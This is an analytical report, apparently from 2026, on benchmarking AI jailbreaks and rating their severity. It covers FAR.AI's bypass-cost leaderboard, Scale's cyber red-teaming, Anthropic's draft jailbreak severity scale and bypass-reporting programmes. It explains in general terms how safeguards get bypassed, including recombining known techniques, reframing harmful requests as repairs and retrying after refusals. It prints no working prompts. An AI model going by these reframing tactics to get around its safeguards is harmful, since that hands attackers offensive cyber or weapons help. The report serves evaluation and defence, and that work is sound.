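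By this method, finding a universal cyber bypass costs $206 on Grok 4.5 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead gives $24 for cyber on Grok. The Grok estimates range from $24 to $954 for the same results, depending on assumptions about how the attacker works. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the figures are much better for ranking models than for predicting the cost of an attack.

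The announcement also overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area FAR.AI tested. In the paper, a bypass counted if it worked in just one area, and FAR.AI found no universal bypass for biology on Grok 4.5 with either method.

The estimates cover only the price of the queries. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the risk that the developer notices thousands of requests about weapons and closes the account. If a developer cut a model's price, a bypass would also look cheaper even if the model's safeguards hadn't changed.

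*TRACE* (2026) has a measure that avoids the last problem. It divides the average effort per request by the share of requests that succeed, then compares the result with that for the same model without its defences. If an attacker makes 10 attempts per request and succeeds on 5% of requests, each success takes an average of 200 attempts. If the attacker makes 2 attempts per request on the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests, each success takes 2.5, so the defences force the attacker to make 80 times as many attempts per success. However, outside testers can rarely calculate this for a commercial model because they can't switch off its safeguards.

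### What finding no bypass proves

FAR.AI estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal bypass of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its method would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. The paper gives the same lower limit for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. The limit therefore can't show which of two models is stronger when the search found no universal bypass in either.

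The limit comes from a standard statistical rule. If n random trials produce no successes, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 combinations, that is 0.3%. FAR.AI's parts can make more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many bypasses could still work, though many would be near copies of each other.

The rule also applies only to the kinds of attack in the pool. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These include UK AISI's automated method that defeated Anthropic's classifiers earlier in the year. FAR.AI also used only chat messages, with no software tools, whereas the most serious misuse Anthropic has reported involved models working as agents.

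The test was also not hard enough to distinguish between well-protected models. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for the older Claude Opus 4.8 either, but in Anthropic's own tests an automated attacker did far better against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. FAR.AI's test may therefore have missed a real difference between the two models.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. FAR.AI used a language model to judge the answers, and people who checked a sample found that it had missed about 24% of the real successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a bypass would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. For cyber requests, where the judge missed only 11%, a bypass would need to work on about 85%. Missed successes are less of a concern for the stronger models, because reviewers who checked 200 answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ultimately found no successful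 bypasses.

### Why the search can miss a narrow reframing

Amazon's researchers changed one kind of request, and nobody has shown that their wording worked on any other kind. FAR.AI would not credit a technique that narrow. Half of its 72 cyber requests come from six categories, including malware and network intrusion, with six requests in each. None of the six covers finding flaws in source code. A technique that worked on every request in one of these categories and on nothing else would succeed on 6 of the 72, or 8%, and FAR.AI's researchers would probably have dropped it after the first eight requests.

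FAR.AI also chose requests that are hard to make look innocent. For the more technical half, it asked experts whether each request could be reworded to sound harmless without changing its content, and revised those that could. This makes scoring much easier, because any detailed answer is clearly a failure. But it also removes the requests for which reframing works best, so a model could pass the whole test and still explain a vulnerability to anyone who asks for a fix.

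### The Minimal Standard and the standings since July

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop the listed techniques, alone or combined, from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list covers only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the model's answers.

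The standard is meant to expose weak safeguards, and a model that passes may still have other weaknesses. FAR.AI argues that a model that fails is open to attacks its competitors already stop with publicly described methods. It recommends measures such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, and filtering requests and answers separately.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This seems reasonable as a first check, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed so clearly. Treating a pass as sufficient would be less sensible for a model with strong cyber abilities, because the test covers so little about reframing and agents.

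The leaderboard leaves out open-weight models, which are often easier to misuse, although the announcement's title describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model. FAR.AI had tested one open-weight model, the Chinese DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public bypass written for the previous version also worked unchanged. FAR.AI used a bypassed copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for the leaderboard.

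By December, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all replaced the models that FAR.AI ranked in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results for some of the replacements, though on chemical and biological misuse, not cyber. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

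If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to get one chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 to get one from Gemini 4 Neon. Google's newer model therefore still seems easier to bypass than OpenAI's. The results don't show how much either company has improved since July, because Gray Swan counts single successes, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked across most of an area.

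### Scale's cyber test

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models. In September, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts, each a single message. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from scouting a network to stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

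The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1% (fewer than 19 prompts each). The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the 44% measures how often the model gave help that looked usable, not how often that help would have worked, since a specific answer can still be wrong. It also doesn't measure bypass transfer, because it may include prompts that the model would have answered without the tactic.

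Scale's wider method is more interesting for reframed requests because it scores the request and the answer separately. Graders first judge the request without seeing the answer. Oathout and colleagues explain that the same request looks malicious in hindsight if the answer is dangerous and innocent if it is harmless. Graders then judge how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm by asking what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

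The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. Scale rates a working scanner as a medium finding if the user asked for a way to check their own code, and as a critical finding if the user named a target. A purely defensive question can also lead to a failure if the model replies with working attack code.

An evaluator applying this method to the Amazon report would probably rate the request for a fix as defensive and then focus on the answer. A corrected file probably wouldn't count as a failure, but working exploit code could. The result would depend on how much of the exploit demonstration Fable 5 wrote itself, and the public accounts are least clear on that point.

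The method's weakness is that the user controls what goes into the first score. An attacker who doesn't mention a target gets the less serious rating for the same scanner. Scale tells graders to judge a request by what it asks for and to disregard invented job titles, which addresses false information but not omissions.

Scale's percentages come from a single pass-or-fail judgement by a language model, not from this two-part scoring. Scale also recommends testing models as coding agents and having cyber experts assess what they build, but the percentages come from a test of single messages. They are therefore best treated as a quick comparison of how readily models help with offensive cyber tasks. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, and the article partly advertises it, so the results would be more convincing if someone else replicated them.

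### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero on Scale's prompts. The Safety Index, launched on December 1 in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), is meant to keep such a model from ranking first. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

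The weight given to refusals can change which model ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 90% and answers 95%. The permissive model scores higher, about 92 to 89, if refusals count for two-thirds of the score, but the cautious one scores higher, about 93 to 91, if they count for four-fifths. A security team that depends on getting answers would do better to compare the two rates separately.

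The index covers 56 models and has five parts. Four are adapted from public tests, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when common bypass techniques are used. One of the public tests is *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs harmful prompts written by experts with harmless counterparts. Scale Labs, part of the company behind the cyber test, runs the original version of *FORTRESS* and reports separate scores for risky answers and unnecessary refusals.

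For now, the index includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scores easier to defend but excludes most of the dual-use work at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. A model could score very well and still block a large share of ordinary security work, because the index pairs its harmless requests with clear-cut harms rather than borderline ones.

The firm developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft and had support from about two dozen other organisations, including Scale and Gray Swan. Several of these partners develop models or sell safety testing, so they have an interest in which risks the index covers.

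Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any safety classifier. The comparison is realistic for an attacker, who can download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier. It is less fair to a company that adds a classifier when it serves the same model to customers.

### Blocks by the service and refusals by the model

The Safety Index also distinguishes requests that the service blocks from those that the model itself refuses. FAR.AI's data show why this is useful. Before trying any bypasses, FAR.AI sent each harmful request ten times and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model wrote anything. The ranges below cover two sets of requests, one more technical and the other more openly harmful.

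| Model | Cyber requests blocked by the service | Universal cyber bypass found | Biology requests blocked by the service | Universal biology bypass found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | No | 100% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–94% | No | 81–100% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | Yes | 97–100% | Not by random search |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | Yes | 81–83% | No |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 refused nearly all of the plain cyber requests without any blocks by their services. Combinations of known techniques then bypassed both models' refusals. In biology, where the services blocked most requests, FAR.AI's random search found no universal bypass for either model. This comparison is especially informative because the models and techniques were the same in both subjects, while the protection differed.

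This is still only a correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no universal bypass in chemistry, although its service blocked less than 3% of the plain chemistry requests. Good refusal training, or a check that acts later, may have protected it.

The service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 in all five areas. FAR.AI therefore learned a good deal about Anthropic's classifiers but very little about whether the model itself would have refused if they had failed. Weaknesses in a second layer of defence can go unnoticed for a long time because the first layer blocks the requests that would expose them.

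### What a test of reframing would need

A tester could measure the effect of reframing by writing each task in several matched versions. Existing tests already do parts of this. *XSTest*, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous. Stanford's AIMS Lab now lists it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful tasks in different literary styles while keeping their intent, then checks whether models still refuse. Scale writes one topic in four ways and checks whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

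The most useful design for the dispute over repairs and security reviews would combine these ideas. Each task would have a legitimate and a harmful version, and the tester would describe each version both as security work and as a repair. The harmful version would need some evidence that a classifier could use, such as an earlier message showing that the user has no permission. The invented figures below show the share of requests that each of two classifiers blocks.

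| Request | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, described as security work | 98% | 85% |
| Harmful, described as a repair | 20% | 75% |
| Legitimate, described as security work | 90% | 25% |
| Legitimate, described as a repair | 10% | 15% |

Whether A blocks a request depends mostly on how the user describes the work. Its block rate drops by about 80 percentage points when the user calls the work a repair, whether or not the work is legitimate. B's block rate drops by only 10 points, and B blocks harmful requests far more often than legitimate ones however the user describes them. A test that used only the first row would put A ahead.

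Some pairs would have no visible difference, so it would be unfair to score a classifier on telling them apart. The tester should report these pairs separately, since they show how much of the problem a better classifier cannot solve.

Testers also need to compare the answers. If the tester plants flaws in new code, a grader can record whether each answer reveals where the flaw is, what kind it is and what input triggers it. The grader should not know how the tester described the task, as in Scale's method. Comparing the repair with the security review would then show how much the classifier protected by blocking one and allowing the other. The public accounts of Amazon's experiment don't include this comparison.

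The test would need many kinds of reframing, not just many prompts. By the rule of three, if about 300 independent attempts all failed, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% get through. But 300 paraphrases of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide little more evidence than a handful would.

The tester should also continue after a refusal, because real users reword their requests and try again. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests in which four chatbots first refused investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, then gave them information the agency judged viable for planning attacks. A score based only on first replies would have counted all four as safe.

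Outsiders may find such a test hard to run and publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover bypasses, and that confidentiality agreements can prevent testers from publishing what they find. These problems would be particularly serious for a study of reframing, because the researchers would have to send many requests that look like repeated attempts to get around a block.

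## Rating how serious a bypass is

In June 2026, David Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix any hole in Fable 5's safeguards, "big or small", while Anthropic considered Amazon's finding too minor to justify a recall. They had no shared scale for rating how serious a bypass was. When the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

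Developers need a way to grade bypasses because they can't expect to block them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. A severity scale is meant to rate how hard the remaining bypasses are to find and how much damage they would do, which the proof doesn't establish.

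### Four axes and five levels

The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a bypass on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
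- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

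Capability gain, the first axis, concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization, the third, mostly concerns skill at using a language model. A bypass that takes a very skilled prompter a week to reproduce could still yield an exploit that few hackers could write, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

An attacker gains less capability from a bypass when the model's output is unreliable. If the model lists fifty suspected flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

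The scoring then follows three rules:

1. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, reviewers add up the four scores and convert the sum into a level.
3. Reviewers may raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. The bypass may have produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to protect. Or it may be much worse when combined with another unsolved problem.

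Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to explain a harmless example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) is CJS-0, because ordinary tutorials cover it.

### The same output at two dates

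Log4Shell, discovered in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. Anthropic rates three hypothetical bypasses that each get a model to find this flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool can find it, so the capability gain is large and the bypasses are severe. The third involves a present-day model. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

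This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what an attacker gains from the bypass. It also means a rating needs a date. A bypass that was serious in June could fall to CJS-0 by December without any repair, because someone has released an open-weight model that does the same work. The discoverability score can rise, since a confidential technique that scored 0 gets the maximum once somebody posts it online. Developers would therefore have to rescore old findings after a leak or a major model release.

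The choice of comparison tools matters as much as the date. Suppose one reworded request defeats the safeguards of all the leading models. If each developer counted its rivals' models as available tools, each could report a capability gain of zero, even though attackers had gained access to all of them. To avoid this, reviewers should compare the output only with what other tools provide without a bypass.

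None of the four axes directly measures whether a bypass transfers to other models; breadth counts only the tasks a technique works on. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does list transferability among the things to consider before publishing a finding, along with severity, scalability and how easily developers can patch the weakness. A government deciding whom to warn about a bypass first needs to know whether it transfers, while a developer rating a bypass of its own model has little need to know this.

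### Scoring the Amazon finding

If a reviewer accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and scores only what Amazon's researchers obtained, the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. The reviewer then doesn't score the other axes, so the ordinary wording and its success on several pieces of code don't affect the rating.

Suppose the reviewer decides that Fable 5 helped slightly more than the alternatives, perhaps because its answers were more reliable, and scores the gain as 1. The marks below are illustrative, not Anthropic's, and rest on two assumptions: every axis is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 4, and sums of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to CJS-1, 2, 3 and 4.

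| Axis | If the gain is zero | If the gain is small | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | The disputed judgement |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3 | Plain wording, then some steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | Ordinary words that the press has since quoted |
| Sum | – | 9 | |
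| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 | |

One extra point on the first axis adds nine to the total and moves the finding from "none" to "high". A more lenient reviewer might take a point off one of the other axes and lower the result to CJS-2. Different boundaries between the levels would also change the result, but any conversion in which a sum of 9 counts as more than trivial will produce a large jump.

The jump is partly a result of how the scale handles zero. Suppose the risk from a bypass is roughly its capability gain multiplied by its breadth, its ease of use and its availability. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

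log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", so it is reasonable to add the scores, which amounts to multiplying the underlying factors. Zero gain needs a separate rule because it makes the product zero however large the other factors are, and a sum of ordinary scores can't express that. A gain very close to zero should also make the risk very small, but if the lowest positive score is 1, a trivial advantage counts for as much as a modest one.

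Reviewers will also find it hardest to tell a small gain from no gain, and the scale is most sensitive there. Telling two nearly equal success rates apart can take thousands of attempts, and few developers will run that many for every report they receive, so the reviewer has to decide how small a difference to treat as none.

The reviewer must also decide whether to score the answers Amazon obtained or everything the technique could obtain. CJS-0 is well supported for the answers, but nobody has publicly tested the technique on hard flaws, so its capability gain is unknown and can't be assumed to be zero.

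Capping the level at the capability-gain score would make the first judgement less decisive. A gain of 1 would then give at most CJS-1, and the Amazon finding would move by one level instead of three. But the cap would underrate a public technique that gives a little help to thousands of unskilled attackers. Anthropic could keep its ability to raise the level for such cases.

The rule against lowering a level has the opposite effect. On the same assumptions, a public, easy and very broad technique with a gain of 1 scores 13, while a confidential technique with a gain of 4 that is narrow and hard to use might score 6. Reviewers could raise the second technique's level if it had produced something exceptionally dangerous, but they could not lower the first technique's level even if they all thought it was only a nuisance.

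Another measure that doesn't depend on rival models would help. *CyberDualEval* (2026), an academic test of dual-use cyber risks, uses a Task Weaponization Score with four levels. The score estimates how much more work it would take to turn an adequate answer to a request into an unauthorised attack. At level 3, for example, the answer provides a general, reusable means of exploitation but doesn't achieve the attacker's final aim. A proof that an old flaw exists keeps the same score even after every scanner can find that flaw.

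This measure would probably rate the exploit demonstration in Amazon's experiment as more serious than a corrected file, because a corrected file leaves most of the work to the attacker and the demonstration leaves less. It can't replace capability gain as a measure, because it ignores what attackers can get elsewhere. But outsiders could check it by reading the output, without testing a dozen other models.

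### What two decades of scoring software flaws suggest

Anthropic modeled the scale, CJS, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Beraud (2024), in *Log4Shell*, reports that NIST gave Log4Shell a 10. Getting a model to find that flaw today scores zero on CJS, which rates a way of getting help from a model. CVSS rates the flaw itself, which is still a serious problem for a company running the old version of Log4j.

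FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, divides the measurements of a flaw into four groups in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*. The "base" measurements cover qualities that stay the same over time and for every user. The "threat" measurements cover what changes over time, the "environmental" ones cover what is particular to one user's systems, and the fourth group holds supplemental information. Until someone fills in the threat and environmental details, the calculation assumes the highest severity for both.

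A CVSS score starts near its worst case and usually falls as more information comes in, but a CJS rating depends from the start on a comparison with other tools, which takes time. Anthropic had not yet published its comparison when the government imposed the export controls. An accurate rating at that point would have been a range, perhaps "CJS-0 to CJS-3, depending on tests of other models". Officials might still have imposed the controls, but they would have known which evidence could change their minds.

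Resilient Cyber argues that a CVSS base score measures severity "in a vacuum", without accounting for whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, or what the system does. The article cites research that found organisations relying on CVSS severity alone might as well choose which flaws to fix at random. Even so, the US government for years based its repair deadlines mainly on these scores.

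Security teams have since added other tools. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-driven deadlines with a decision framework, SSVC, which accounts for factors such as active exploitation and public exposure.

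Anthropic's draft has the first of these weaknesses, since none of its four axes covers whether anyone is using the bypass. Yet Anthropic's June post gives, as its example of the most severe class, a bypass that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A reviewer could raise the level for such a case, but active misuse is important enough to record separately, because a narrow bypass that criminals use every day may need attention sooner than a broad one that only its discoverer knows.

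Resilient Cyber also argues that ratings should reflect which systems a model can access. The same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent with control of a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. This is a good argument when an outsider tricks a company's own agent, but it matters less for the bypasses in the Fable 5 dispute, because the attacker in those cases is the user and chooses which tools to connect to the model.

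A single level also leaves out the reasons for it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about success rates, which combine how fully a model complied, how harmful the result was and how much effort it took to get. It recommends reporting these separately, along with a curve of successes against number of attempts. For Amazon's finding, officials would learn more from "gain 0 or 1, narrow, easy, public" than from "CJS-3", and they would see where the disagreement lay.

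### Who should do the scoring

On June 30, before it published the draft, Anthropic wrote that all reported bypasses of Fable 5 were minor. The same post contained the first outline of the four axes. The first axis, which can end the scoring on its own, measures the same thing Anthropic had based its defence on. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the company had designed the scale around the result it wanted.

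Part of this criticism has good answers. It is sensible to measure an attacker's gain over existing tools, and Anthropic would need to do so even if it had never had a dispute with the government. Some of the other rules work against a developer's interests. A company trying to minimise its incidents would be unlikely to forbid itself to lower a score, or to give full marks for discoverability to any technique simple enough to guess. But these rules apply only after the reviewer has found some capability gain, so a developer that records a gain of zero never has to apply them.

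Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies that build the models will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's scores for its own flaws. The article recommends moving the work to a body with broader membership, preferably OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, but also from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would add outsiders without removing the developers.

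Anthropic's partners provide a limited check on these ratings. Amazon found the bypass and took it seriously enough to tell the government, so its agreement to a low score would be some evidence that the score is right. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and have reasons to challenge a rating that is too lenient, but they will also have to rate bypasses of their own models, which gives all the partners an interest in a lenient scale.

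The government is better placed to check the capability gain, because CAISI can test many companies' models. Anthropic has promised to give government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, notify them of significant bypasses, and share new safeguards for independent testing. If CAISI scored a finding separately and published its score beside the developer's, readers could see any disagreement. The government also has a stake in how the June incident is scored, since a low score would make its own order look excessive.

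Even with an agreed score, officials would still have to decide what to do. Sacks's standard amounts to acting at every level above zero, and perhaps at zero too. The draft doesn't set a level at which a government should restrict a model, which is a political decision about acceptable risk. Officials could at least use the scale to state their threshold before an incident, when nobody yet knows which company it will affect.

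### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes, so the proposal keeps the main idea of the July draft, that the seriousness of a bypass depends on how much it adds to what attackers can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

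Through the Forum, the approach reaches companies beyond Anthropic and its named partners. In June, the Forum's executive director listed six member firms in *Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony* (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list adds two large developers, Meta and OpenAI, to the four companies Anthropic had named. However, membership doesn't commit a company to using the scale.

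Some of the companies for which a common scale would matter most are outside the group. SpaceXAI is not on Meserole's list, although its Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to bypass in FAR.AI's ranking. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are also missing, and their open-weight models largely determine what an attacker can get without a bypass. The scale can still use the Moonshot and Zhipu models for comparison, because reviewers can simply download them.

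Moving the scale to the Forum does little to answer the objection about ownership, because the Forum is industry-supported and its members would still be rating their own products. Some developers seem to prefer this arrangement for standards generally. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Independent scorers would make the scale more credible than another industry endorsement would.

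### How researchers report a bypass

Nobody can rate a bypass that its discoverer has nowhere to report. Amazon could telephone Anthropic and the White House, but most researchers can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Anthropic ran two very different programmes:

| | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bypasses |
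|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Researchers Anthropic has accepted |
| Confidentiality agreement | None | Required |
| Payment | None | Bounty |
| Publication | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Legally unclear |

Anthropic's cyber programme, launched through HackerOne after the June dispute, is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the shutdown had given Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. Another reason may be that weapons information is more dangerous. That danger justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but it is a weak argument for a permanent ban on saying that a bypass existed and that the company has fixed it.

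Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta offered less, excluding bypasses from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products, which let a researcher flag a single answer but not explain the technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

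A good channel for reporting bypasses doesn't settle how developers will respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even when FAR.AI reports a finding, developers listen but dispute its severity, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. They suggest that developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a universal bypass after boasting about their red-teaming, and a written record of a known risk that could help someone who later sues. This account comes from one side of these disagreements and includes no figures for how often they happen, but the incentives are real.

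Anthropic's one commitment on timing is to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of bypass immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Because the commitment takes effect only once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, a dispute over the score can delay the repair.

A published rubric would help, because a researcher could challenge a particular mark instead of a general verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft for this reason and want similar rubrics for other dangerous subjects. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. For Amazon's finding, the expert could have focused on whether the capability gain was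 really zero.

They also propose that developers accept reports all year and limit confidentiality agreements. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. The agreements would also let them inform governments and any other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a private way to share such information. An agreement they signed in March 2025, described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, lets them exchange details of vulnerabilities, including bypasses. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared collections of bypasses and improved safety methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. The channel doesn't help researchers who have nobody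 to report to, and the agreement doesn't include developers outside the Forum.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, score them against one rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers supply, and report how long each company took. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

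A clearinghouse could also run the cross-industry tests for transfer that CNAS wants from the government. If its staff recorded which models needed a bypass, the tests would also provide the comparison needed for a capability-gain score.

Waiting periods work less well for some bypasses than for software flaws. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, so downloaded copies will still have the weakness after the period ends. The benchmark's test for publication is whether the details merely document a weakness or make it materially easier to exploit. With an elaborate attack, a researcher can usually describe the idea and withhold the working prompt. But Amazon's technique was three ordinary words, so describing it accurately meant giving it away.
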